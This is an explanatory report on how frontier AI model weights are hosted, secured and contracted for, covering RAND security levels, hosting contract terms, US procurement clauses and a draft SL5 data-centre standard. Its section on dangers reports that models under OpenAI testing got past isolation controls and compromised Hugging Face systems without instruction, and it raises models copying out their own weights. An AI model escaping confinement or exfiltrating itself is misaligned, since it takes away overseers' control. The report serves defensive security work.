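# Third-party hosting and custody of powerful AI models

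## What custody of an AI model means and who holds the models now

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a set of very large files. They contain the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the system gives useful output. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them and has enough of the right chips can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend heavily to produce weights, then often run them on machines someone else owns.

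Custody of a model is physical and technical control over its weights and the machines that run it. The custodian is the body with that control, which may be the developer, a contractor or a state body. A host is a company other than the developer that operates the machines where a model is stored or run. Under state custody, the custodian is a government body, even if a contractor does the work under the government's direction. Custody and hosting do not determine who owns the model. A developer can hold every legal right in a model while only the host's staff have physical access to the disks.

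A custodian has two tasks. The first is to keep outsiders from taking the model or misusing it. Copying the weights out of the place that holds them without authorisation is called exfiltration. The second task is confinement, which means keeping a running model's actions inside the systems it is meant to use. A custodian can succeed at one task and fail at the other. For example, a data centre with strong protection against theft may run a model with a poorly restricted internet connection, and a well-confined model may be stored on a disk that a technician can carry home.

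### Why a file is harder to keep than an object

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and working as before, so the owner has to notice the copying itself. Recovering a stolen copy also achieves little, because there may be others and nobody can prove that there are none.

RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two cases involved language models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks came through someone the developer had trusted with a copy, rather than through a break-in. Meta was already giving its model to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee.

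Custody has to cover every copy because, as RAND points out, a thorough defence fails if a less protected copy exists elsewhere. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart mentioned that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the expense of training it, which is far greater than the expense of running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of its computations, but might work that out from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that a stolen weight file is usable at once, with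 no further research. The thief can also retrain the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) contrasts this with using prompts to trick a hosted model, which may produce bad behaviour for a while but never gives the attacker an unconstrained copy.

The size of frontier model weights makes them harder to steal. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that they run to terabytes. Nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and they are harder to move out unseen than a document. Thiergart observes that a valuable training technique, by contrast, can be a couple of lines of code. So of all a developer's secrets, the weights are probably the ones a good custodian has the best chance of protecting.

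### Four dangers

The most familiar danger is theft by outsiders. OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and, according to IAPS, did not notify the authorities, because it believed the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. A breach of a developer does not necessarily involve the theft of a model. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

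A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its file, by training its own model on the original's answers. This is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning from three US agencies that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Even perfect security for the disks that hold a model does not prevent distillation, because the rival collects the answers through the ordinary service.

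The custodian's own staff are also a risk. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. An insider with access to an unreleased model could do more damage. Researchers routinely test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the refusals built into the public product. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a hypothetical case in which a malicious insider uses such a model to mount a large cyberattack, or has it send its own weights to a foreign government.

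Permitted users can misuse a model even when its security has not been breached. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes people using Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. It could do so only because the model ran on a system it oversaw, which is one of the stronger practical arguments for keeping custody of a model.

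The last danger comes from the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards in 2026 got past their isolation controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it. Thiergart argues that security teams should treat such models as a new kind of insider threat. On this view, the dangers overlap, because a model that can act on its network might copy out its own weights.

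### Who holds the machines, the keys and the off switch

Custody of an AI model consists of three powers, which different bodies can hold: control of the machines, control of the keys, and the ability to stop the model's use. The keys include the cryptographic keys that unlock stored weights and the credentials that let a person or program use them. A developer can cut off users or withdraw a service, and whoever runs the machines can shut the machines down, but neither action deletes a copy that has already been moved elsewhere.

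Developers and hosts seldom publish who holds which key, so an outsider has to infer the usual division from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Machines | Keys | Off switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own site | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud or rented data centre | Host | Usually the developer, though ordinary machines must decrypt the weights to run them | Developer for the service, host for the machines |
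| Customer's premises | Customer | Customer, unless special hardware keeps the weights sealed | Customer |
| Outside evaluator's environment | Evaluator for the test systems, usually the developer for the model | Developer, unless it hands over the weights | Developer for the model, evaluator for the test |
| Government laboratory | Laboratory or its contractor | Depends on the agreement | Laboratory |

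In OpenAI's internal testing, the developer holds all three powers. The models in the Hugging Face incident included a pre-release model, and they ran in what Transformer calls the company's own isolated environment. In the same period, OpenAI pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns and had no customer or host to persuade. However, the term "own site" can overstate what the developer owns, since it may run its own environment, with its own staff and rules, on rented machines.

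Renting is common. Through Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, cloud customers use Claude on Amazon's infrastructure. OpenAI calls services that host and run models "inference providers". Placing a model with a host adds people who might steal it, but it can also improve security. RAND notes that organisations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern cloud providers. This matters most for small developers without a capable security team.

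Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, equipment that sits in the customer's own data centre and can run behind an air gap, with no outside network connection. The customer holds the machines and can switch them off, while Google must rely on the hardware and the contract to protect its weights. RAND treats this arrangement, where another organisation runs the model independently, as a separate environment to defend.

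An open-weight release gives everyone who downloads the model full custody of a copy. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3, each downloader came to control the model, the machines running it and the off switch. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. RAND leaves published models out of its analysis because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

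Outside evaluators usually get access to a model without custody of it. When the UK's AI Security Institute tests a model before release, the developer normally keeps the weights and provides an interface, which the institute connects to its own test systems. Deeper tests require deeper access, which raises security concerns. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has drawn up a matrix that maps types of evaluator access to the security risks they bring.

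In the best-known arrangement with a government laboratory, OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. OpenAI still owns the model, but the laboratory controls the building and the machine, so it has the final say on whether the model runs there.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for judging a custodian's security comes from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, while others involve bribed staff, tampered equipment, or soldiers taking over the building. RAND included a vector if it found a real-world example, if most of the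 experts who commented thought the attack likely to emerge soon, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class. A defence against a given attack went into the lowest level at which the assumed attacker could plausibly carry it out. That procedure produced Security Levels 1 to 5, with SL1 aimed at the weakest class and SL5 at the strongest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions of the attackers:

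| Level | Assumed attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one employee with real access and few resources | Up to $1 million |
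| SL4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people from several trades, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how often the attacks they cover can occur. The most capable states can mount SL4 operations more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful of operations they care about most. A developer whose model matters to a foreign government should probably treat SL4 attacks as routine. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously, requiring only a plausible claim that the system would thwart most SL5 operations, whereas a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker.

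The host's position changes as the security level rises. At SL1, using a cloud provider's ordinary data centre helps meet the requirements. SL3 cuts the number of people with access and lets them reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, the weights must also be protected from the host's own administrators through confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing. SL5 puts stored weights on a completely isolated network, except for those of models in production use.

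The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but opinions on the top two levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens.

Two limits of the scale matter for hosting. RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and set aside the misuse of legitimate access. A high security level therefore does not show that a model is confined, though some of the same protections help with confinement. The analysis also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND acknowledges that a company has a significantly harder job if its own government might use state powers against it.

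### What level the industry reaches

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists published safety policies from twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and identifies weight security as one of their common elements. The companies include Microsoft and Amazon, both large cloud operators, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

It is less clear what the policies commit companies to do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover all of risk management, including weight security, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they do. The researchers found that phrases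 such as "as appropriate" qualified significant decisions, and that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification.

In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised that a future security standard would protect model weights against theft by state-level adversaries, but it put off defining the standard. AI Lab Watch, a critical commentary on AI companies, replied that neither Anthropic nor its competitors seemed on track to achieve that protection by 2027.

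Outside estimates of developers' actual security are few and rest on impressions. The most specific comes from Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5. In May 2025 she estimated that most frontier developers were at the end of SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some others far behind. She said this was her own estimate and that no company had published one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* supports her upper bound, placing current best practice at frontier developers below SL5. Bengio and colleagues also found that security varies across the industry, and noted that companies lack classified intelligence about the threats they face.

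No comparable estimate by level exists for data centres. IAPS, drawing on 21 experts, concluded that the facilities now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. It expects many of the new facilities to be outside the West, where it thinks they will be especially vulnerable.

The publications of 2026 are consistent with this picture but do not prove it. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attacks, for adoption within six to twelve months. RAND would be unlikely to write such a guide if it thought most developers had already reached SL3. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already apply the measures of the lower levels. Thiergart's guess of SL2 to SL3 is compatible with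 both, though it is more than a year old and companies may have changed levels since.

A theft could have gone undetected or unreported, so the absence of any confirmed theft is limited reassurance. Copying a model leaves the original in place, RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and IAPS says most AI companies have no duty to report incidents.

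In 2024 RAND held that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest level on the scale. By August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that builders could build an SL5 facility with proven technology, and a draft standard for the level aims at 2028 or 2029. RAND's design is for running finished models, not for training them. It requires fixed software, little connectivity and tight limits on who may enter, so a company that sells a chatbot to the public could not work that way. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

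## What the hosting contract can and cannot secure

A developer that leaves a model on another company's machines gives up physical control of it and gets contractual promises in return. Developers and hosts rarely publish hosting contracts for frontier models, so outsiders have to infer the terms from ordinary cloud practice and from government deals, where some of the wording becomes public.

### The terms of a custody contract

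The contract first needs to define what the host holds. A host's machines make backups and caches as they work, and its engineers create temporary copies while fixing faults. The host may also hold fine-tuned versions, which have been trained further for one customer. A duty to protect "the model file" might not cover any of these. A careful developer would define the protected material as the weights and all their copies and derivatives, wherever the host's systems store them.

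The contract should specify who can unlock the stored weights, and whether the host may ever do so without the developer's approval. A developer that keeps the keys can refuse to unlock the weights on a machine it distrusts, and it doesn't need to win a lawsuit first. On ordinary hardware this protection is limited, because the host's administrators may be able to read the decrypted weights from memory while the model runs.

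The contract should give the host the right to run the model for agreed services, but no right to study it, retrain it or move it elsewhere. A single adverb can weaken such a restriction. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, examines an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon under which nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Unless the contract defines domestic surveillance, the parties could argue about whether the ban covers personal information that turns up incidentally in a wider task. A hosting contract that forbids only "knowing" copying of weights would have the same gap.

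If the contract requires only "reasonable security", a court decides after a loss what the host should have done. Naming one of RAND's security levels is better, but the levels describe which attackers a system could probably withstand, and no host can honestly guarantee that. A host can promise to install particular controls, so the parties could attach RAND's list of controls for SL3 to the contract, and an inspector could check whether the host has installed them.

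Audit rights let the developer, or an auditor it trusts, visit the building, read the access logs and test the defences. Hosts often resist because other customers share the same data halls, and offer an outside auditor's certificate instead. A certificate is useful evidence about the controls the auditor examined, but much weaker evidence about something like a temporary copy of the model that an engineer made last week.

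In an incident-notice clause, the event that triggers the duty to report matters at least as much as the deadline. A host that must report a theft within 72 hours of "discovering" it has no duty to report one it hasn't noticed, and a theft that leaves the original in place is easy to miss. The developer is better protected if the contract requires the host to report suspected unauthorized access, keep logs, and hand them over.

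Flow-down terms oblige a contractor to bind its subcontractors to the same duties. Without them, a cloud company may have made detailed promises about a model while the firm that runs its building has made none.

The suspension clause sets out who may stop the service and on what grounds. The host will want to cut off a customer that doesn't pay, and the developer will want to stop the service at the first sign of a breach. Stopping the service leaves the model's files on the disks, so the developer also needs the right to lock the keys and have the host wipe its machines.

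When the contract ends, a promise to return a file achieves very little, so the developer has to rely on the deletion clause. The host usually signs a certificate saying it has deleted everything, but the developer can't fully verify this. Destroying the keys to encrypted copies is more dependable because it makes even a forgotten encrypted backup unreadable, though it doesn't help if there is an unencrypted copy or somebody has already duplicated a key.

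Commercial hosts also commonly cap their liability at some multiple of the customer's fees, often about a year's worth, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Customers with bargaining power can get a higher cap for security breaches, and in many places a court will set a cap aside if the host acted deliberately or with gross negligence. But hosting fees have no particular relation to what a model is worth or to the harm a stolen copy could do.

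### How the form of the deal changes the developer's rights

Two developers could agree on identical limits on use with the same government department and still have quite different means of enforcing them, depending largely on what kind of agreement each signed and with whom.

In a direct contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government purchasing, the developer gets standard clauses and a standard dispute process. The government can end the contract for its own convenience and order changes, which are powers no private customer has. As Tillipman explains, a contractor that objects must typically keep performing and file a claim later under the Contract Disputes Act, where the usual remedy is money.

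An "other transaction" agreement isn't governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Congress created the form to let agencies buy research and prototypes with less procedure, and the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to it. The parties can agree to a similar disputes process but don't have to. Their rights to terminate, bring a dispute or obtain a remedy depend on what they negotiate. A developer might get better protection than the FAR offers if it has a strong bargaining position, or hardly any if it is in a hurry.

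In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement of this type, worth up to $200 million. OpenAI negotiated its own Pentagon deal over a few days in early 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later conceded that it was "rushed". Tillipman argues that outsiders can't assess whether the deal's limits are enforceable, because OpenAI didn't disclose which kind of agreement it had signed.

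In the third arrangement, the developer may have no contract with the agency. It sells the model to the company that holds the government contract, known as the prime contractor, which builds it into a larger product. Anthropic's Claude also reached classified military networks this way, as part of the Maven Smart System made by the data company Palantir. Any limit the developer wants must then appear in both its commercial agreement with the prime contractor and the prime contractor's agreement with the government. If the government agreement omits the limit, the developer can complain to the prime contractor but has no contractual claim against the agency using the model.

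Cloud platforms can also act as middlemen between AI developers and government agencies. In 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, AI companies were offering their models to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited for their own approval under FedRAMP, the federal scheme for vetting cloud services. This arrangement gives the developer a host that has already passed the government's checks, but the host's contract determines much of what the developer can see and stop.

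According to a Mondaq briefing on defence sales, a supplier's duties also depend on whether the system runs with the agency, with a prime contractor or on the supplier's own service. Even when the software runs elsewhere, sensitive but unclassified government information can reach the supplier, for example through support work. The supplier may then need a segregated environment that meets a federal security standard, and it may have to report incidents to the Defense Department. These duties exist to protect the government's information, so any protection they give the supplier's own weights is incidental.

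### Technical control and what a court can order

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the current American approach "regulation by contract". She mainly argues that enforcing limits on military AI depends less on the contract's terms than on the technical controls a vendor can keep once the model is inside a government system or another company's product.

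When a contract permits any lawful use, the government is the first to interpret what is lawful, and it acts on its interpretation. The contractor can dispute that interpretation, but the dispute is resolved months or years after the use. Termination also comes after the use, and it withdraws the technology altogether. It may not be possible either, since Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude running until it had a replacement. The remaining option is controls that operate at the moment of use. OpenAI says its Pentagon deployment runs only in the cloud, where the company can monitor use, update the classifiers that screen requests, and check for itself that nobody has crossed its limits.

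Tillipman doubts that even this is secure. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days, and to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. She thinks the second instruction covers software safeguards as well as contract terms. If OpenAI's classifiers block something the law allows, it isn't clear which part of the agreement takes precedence. Altman told staff he hoped good models would keep the government working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", a position in which a vendor keeps its controls only as long as the customer tolerates them.

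The claim is most convincing when the customer is the US government, because courts have limited power to enforce a contract against it. The Tucker Act, the statute under which contractors usually sue, confines most contract claims to money, and judges will not generally order an agency to perform a contract or to stop using what it has bought. They can block government action that breaks a statute or the Constitution, but that requires a separate legal claim, which can fail. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington backed the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic over the company's refusal to drop limits on use.

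A hosting contract can give a developer some protection against a private host before any harm occurs. Courts in common-law countries normally award damages, but they can grant an injunction (an order to do something or to stop) when money would be a poor substitute, such as when a valuable secret could be lost. If a developer learns that its host plans to move the weights to an unapproved site, or to keep them after the contract expires, it has a realistic chance of getting an order forbidding that. A host that disobeys the order risks punishment for contempt.

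An injunction can prevent a theft only if the developer finds out in time. Even an emergency hearing takes hours or days to arrange, and copying the files may take less. An injunction also binds the host and those acting with it, so it is little help against a thief nobody has identified. Some courts can order the seizure of stolen secrets, but that also requires knowing where to look.

Technical control also has a weakness, which matters more for theft than for the misuse that concerns Tillipman. The classifiers around a hosted model run as separate software, so someone who copies the weights doesn't copy the classifiers. And on equipment in a customer's building with no outside connection, the developer may have no live controls to operate. In most deals the developer also needs the contract to get its technical controls, because a customer has no other reason to accept cloud-only delivery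 or a vendor's monitoring. The contract and technical controls therefore seem to depend on each other, rather than one replacing the other.

### The US government's new clause for buying language models

On 28 September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the US government, issued a standard clause for buying large language models (GSAR 552.239-7001). It took effect on 19 October. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause applies to new GSA solicitations and that officials may add it to existing contracts. It is currently a "class deviation", which FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes as policy that stands until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule after public comment.

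The clause protects government data but not model weights. Government data means what an agency, or someone acting for it, puts into a model and what the model produces in reply. GSA asked for comments on a draft in June and described the subject as the basic safeguarding of data within language models.

According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies only when the government is buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists chatbots, agents and document tools among the products covered. The clause does not cover a contractor's private back-office use of a model or products in which the model is incidental.

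Contractors must generally keep government data on agreed premises or on services with FedRAMP approval, and separate it from other customers' data. They may not train models on it without express authorisation. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports further duties to encrypt data in transit and keep audit logs. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) sets out most of the deadlines for telling the government when something changes or goes wrong.

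| Event | When the contractor must notify the government |
| --- | --- |
| Adding or replacing a model, or another material change | 30 days beforehand |
| The model's provider announces its retirement | Within 5 business days of the provider's notice |
| A change materially weakens safeguards or performance, or increases bias | Within 7 days |
| The contractor learns of a material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours |
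| A security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily until resolved |

The last row shows that the clause has little to do with weights. Mondaq notes that GSA narrowed the trigger in the final text, so an incident now counts only if it may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. A thief who copied a general-purpose model without touching any agency's prompts or outputs might therefore cause no reportable incident, however valuable the model.

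When a contract ends, the deletion terms require the contractor to permanently delete government data and anything custom-made for the government, including fine-tuned weights, caches, backups and derivatives, and to document the deletion. This is presumably meant to keep government information from surviving inside a contractor's model. A developer could still use the same list when drafting a deletion clause for its own weights.

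The clause helps a little with confining a running model. Contractors must give the government commercially reasonable means of human oversight and intervention and, for systems that work in several steps, a summary of the steps the system recorded. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. An official could use these provisions to reconstruct what an agent did and to switch it off, but a log of its steps doesn't restrict which systems it can reach.

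The clause is hardest on companies in the middle of the supply chain. According to Legal 500, a firm that sells agencies a document tool built on another company's model remains responsible for meeting the requirements even though it doesn't control the model. The firm has to report model changes, incidents and any modifications made for a foreign government, and it may depend on the provider to hear about them. Mondaq notes that the clause overrides the contractor's own commercial terms. But the clause can't change the contractor's separate agreement with a model provider that refuses to renegotiate, so a small firm could owe an agency 30 days' notice of a change that its provider can make without warning.

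GSA softened this somewhat. The contractor must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors, and may use their signed statements and existing security certificates to show compliance. FedScoop reports that if the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor's share of decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of that order's value.

Flow-down now covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI system, to the extent that they handle government data. The June draft had imposed duties by role, such as developer or integrator. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is sensible for a clause about data, but a custodian of weights would need the duties to apply to firms that handle the weights, which can be quite different firms.

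### A worked example with four companies

Suppose a developer has spent $200 million training a model and rents machines from a cloud company to run it. The cloud company leases its hall from a landlord, and the landlord hires a guard firm. One night a guard accepts an expired maintenance pass without phoning to check it, and the visitor leaves with a drive that holds an unencrypted temporary copy of the weights. The hosting contract required encryption only for "the model file", so the cloud company did not breach it by leaving the temporary copy unencrypted.

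Three contracts connect the four companies in a chain. The guard firm promised the landlord competent guarding. The landlord promised the cloud company a secure building. The cloud company promised the developer that it would control access to the hall and, if the developer's lawyers negotiated for it, accepted responsibility for the failures of anyone it hired to help. The guard firm has no contract with the developer. The developer could try suing it for negligence, but common-law courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. In practice, the developer claims against the cloud company, which claims against the landlord, which claims against the guard firm.

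Each company reports a theft up the chain of contracts to its own customer. If each contract allows 72 hours after a company learns of the theft, the guard firm can take three days to tell the landlord, the landlord three more to tell the cloud company, and the cloud company another three to tell the developer. The developer might not learn of the theft until nine days after the guard firm does, even if every company meets its deadline.

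Suppose a court accepts the whole $200 million as the developer's loss, which is generous because the developer still has a working model to sell. The contracts also cap liability at $40 million for the cloud company, $10 million for the landlord and $2 million for the guard firm. These figures are invented, but the caps shrink down the chain as they would if each were based on the size of the contract.

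| Company | Pays to the company above | Recovers from the company below | Bears in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Nothing | $40 million | $160 million |
| Cloud company | $40 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Landlord | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Guard firm | $2 million | Nothing | $2 million |

The firm whose employee made the mistake bears 1% of the loss, and the developer, which had no say in hiring the guards, bears 80%. Higher liability caps would shift some of the loss away from the developer, but only up to what each company or its insurer can pay, and a guard firm is unlikely to have $200 million.

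Flow-down would help more with the events of that night. The developer could require every company in the chain to follow the same rule about checking passes, let the developer's auditors test it, and report a suspected theft directly to the developer within a day. GSA's clause would probably not require any of this, even if the model served a federal agency, because the landlord and the guard firm provide a building and guards, and neither handles government data in the ordinary sense.

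Even if the developer were fully compensated, the thief would still have a working model, and a court order to return the drive would not recover any other copies. Damages are also based only on the developer's loss. A hospital that a criminal later attacks with the model is not a party to any of the three contracts, and the table does not include its losses.

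## The building and the network

Damages are paid after a theft and seldom cover the loss, so a custodian's first defence is to make theft physically difficult. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out one of the most detailed public designs for this in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, and published version 0.1 in March 2026. An unofficial web copy of the SL5 Task Force (2026) text, marked as updated in June, has the same version number. Senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the acknowledgements, being listed there doesn't imply agreement with the whole document.

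The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and new chips. The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and a shielded building takes longer than that to build. The rules are an "overlay" on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what SL5 would add.

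The assumed attacker is at the top of RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that such an attacker can also use a state's infrastructure and the access its agencies have built up over decades.

They also assume the defender is an AI company close to automating its own research. They argue that such a company earns more by using a model for internal research than by having it answer customers, so the company could tolerate a network with no connection to the public.

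### From the fence to the rack

The outer layers are ordinary: a fence, access controls on the building and guarded areas around the sensitive rooms. They give the guards a chance to notice intruders before they reach anything valuable. The "Red Zones" inside these layers must contain every machine with a network path to the protected models or secrets. A "Black Zone" can be in the same building, but nothing in it may have such a path.

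Red Zones follow a suitable subset of Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier with enough soundproofing to prevent eavesdropping. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must be sealed and shielded. The barrier must stay intact wherever a duct, pipe or cable passes through it. That is probably harder to achieve in a data centre than in an office, because AI chips need so much power and cooling.

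People enter through a mantrap, a small chamber with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person following the first. At least two authorised people must be in the zone at all times, and anyone without the highest level of vetting, including an equipment vendor, needs a constant escort. With these controls, one guard's carelessness would not be enough to let in a visitor with an expired maintenance pass.

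The alarm rules, which also come from the intelligence world, require guards to respond within 15 minutes if the secret material is locked in approved containers, and within five if it is out in the open. A rack of running servers can't be locked in a safe, so the five-minute limit presumably applies. A site would need its own guards to meet it reliably. Five minutes is also enough time to pull out a drive, so the alarm is much more useful if the outer layers trigger it.

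A well-equipped attacker nearby may also be able to reconstruct some of a computer's data without touching it, because its circuits emit faint radio signals and its power use varies with the work it is doing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for work on this problem. Under the draft, Red Zones have radio shielding and equipment that smooths the power supply. They allow only wired devices and ban cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment. Racks that handle the protected models go inside further shielded enclosures, though Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how strong that shielding must be.

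*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that outside classified settings, the most widely used standards rarely call for adequate protection against emissions.

Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the finished building, whereas in intelligence practice a government official does. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The question matters a good deal for a developer that rents space, because if the host's officer signs the certificate, the developer is again relying on the host's word.

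Shielding a hall also does not protect the transformers and chillers that keep it running. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, if an attack knocked a US data centre offline, China would probably delay shipments of the parts needed to repair it. The draft's aims include keeping models available, but it leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

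### A network inside a network

An air gap separates the SL5 network from other networks, including the company's ordinary systems. Staff develop, train and use models on it. It can span several sites, including a remote office in a city such as San Francisco, as long as every room with access is a Red Zone. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

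The term "air gap" overstates the isolation of a network that includes long-distance cables. An attacker can reach the ground those cables run through, where only encryption separates the network from the outside. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether such links can withstand an attack by a nation state, even with several encryptors in series.

This network contains the "weight enclaves", which hold every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those that train a model, run it, or study its internal workings. An enclave runs only software that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature, which the machine checks before it runs the code. Nobody may try out commands at a terminal inside the enclave, although AI researchers normally work this way.

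The rest of the SL5 network has looser controls. Researchers and AI models that design their own experiments can run code there before full human review. This code runs on confined machines with limited privileges and no direct access to the protected weights.

An enclave has a narrow, controlled connection to the surrounding SL5 network so that requests can reach the model and answers can come back. It has no direct network connection to enclaves at other sites. Any cable that carries enclave traffic out of a Red Zone must run through hardened and alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. The usual rules for intelligence rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic.

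Text or code from outside may contain hidden material that corrupts a model during training or manipulates it in use. The draft therefore sends all external data to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening won't stop a sophisticated attacker. The design is noticeably weaker against this threat than against the removal of large files.

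### The cap on outbound traffic

The most distinctive rule in the draft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It is meant to let answers through while making the weights take too long to copy. Hardware enforces the limit, so an attacker who has taken over the software can't raise it.

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 8 trillion bits if each parameter is stored in one 8-bit byte. The time to copy the file is its size divided by the speed of the link. Link speed also limits how much useful text the model can send out. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes four bytes per token and 50 tokens per second for each conversation.

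| Outbound limit | Time to copy the model | Conversations the link could carry at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | About 600,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | About 600 |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | About 6 |

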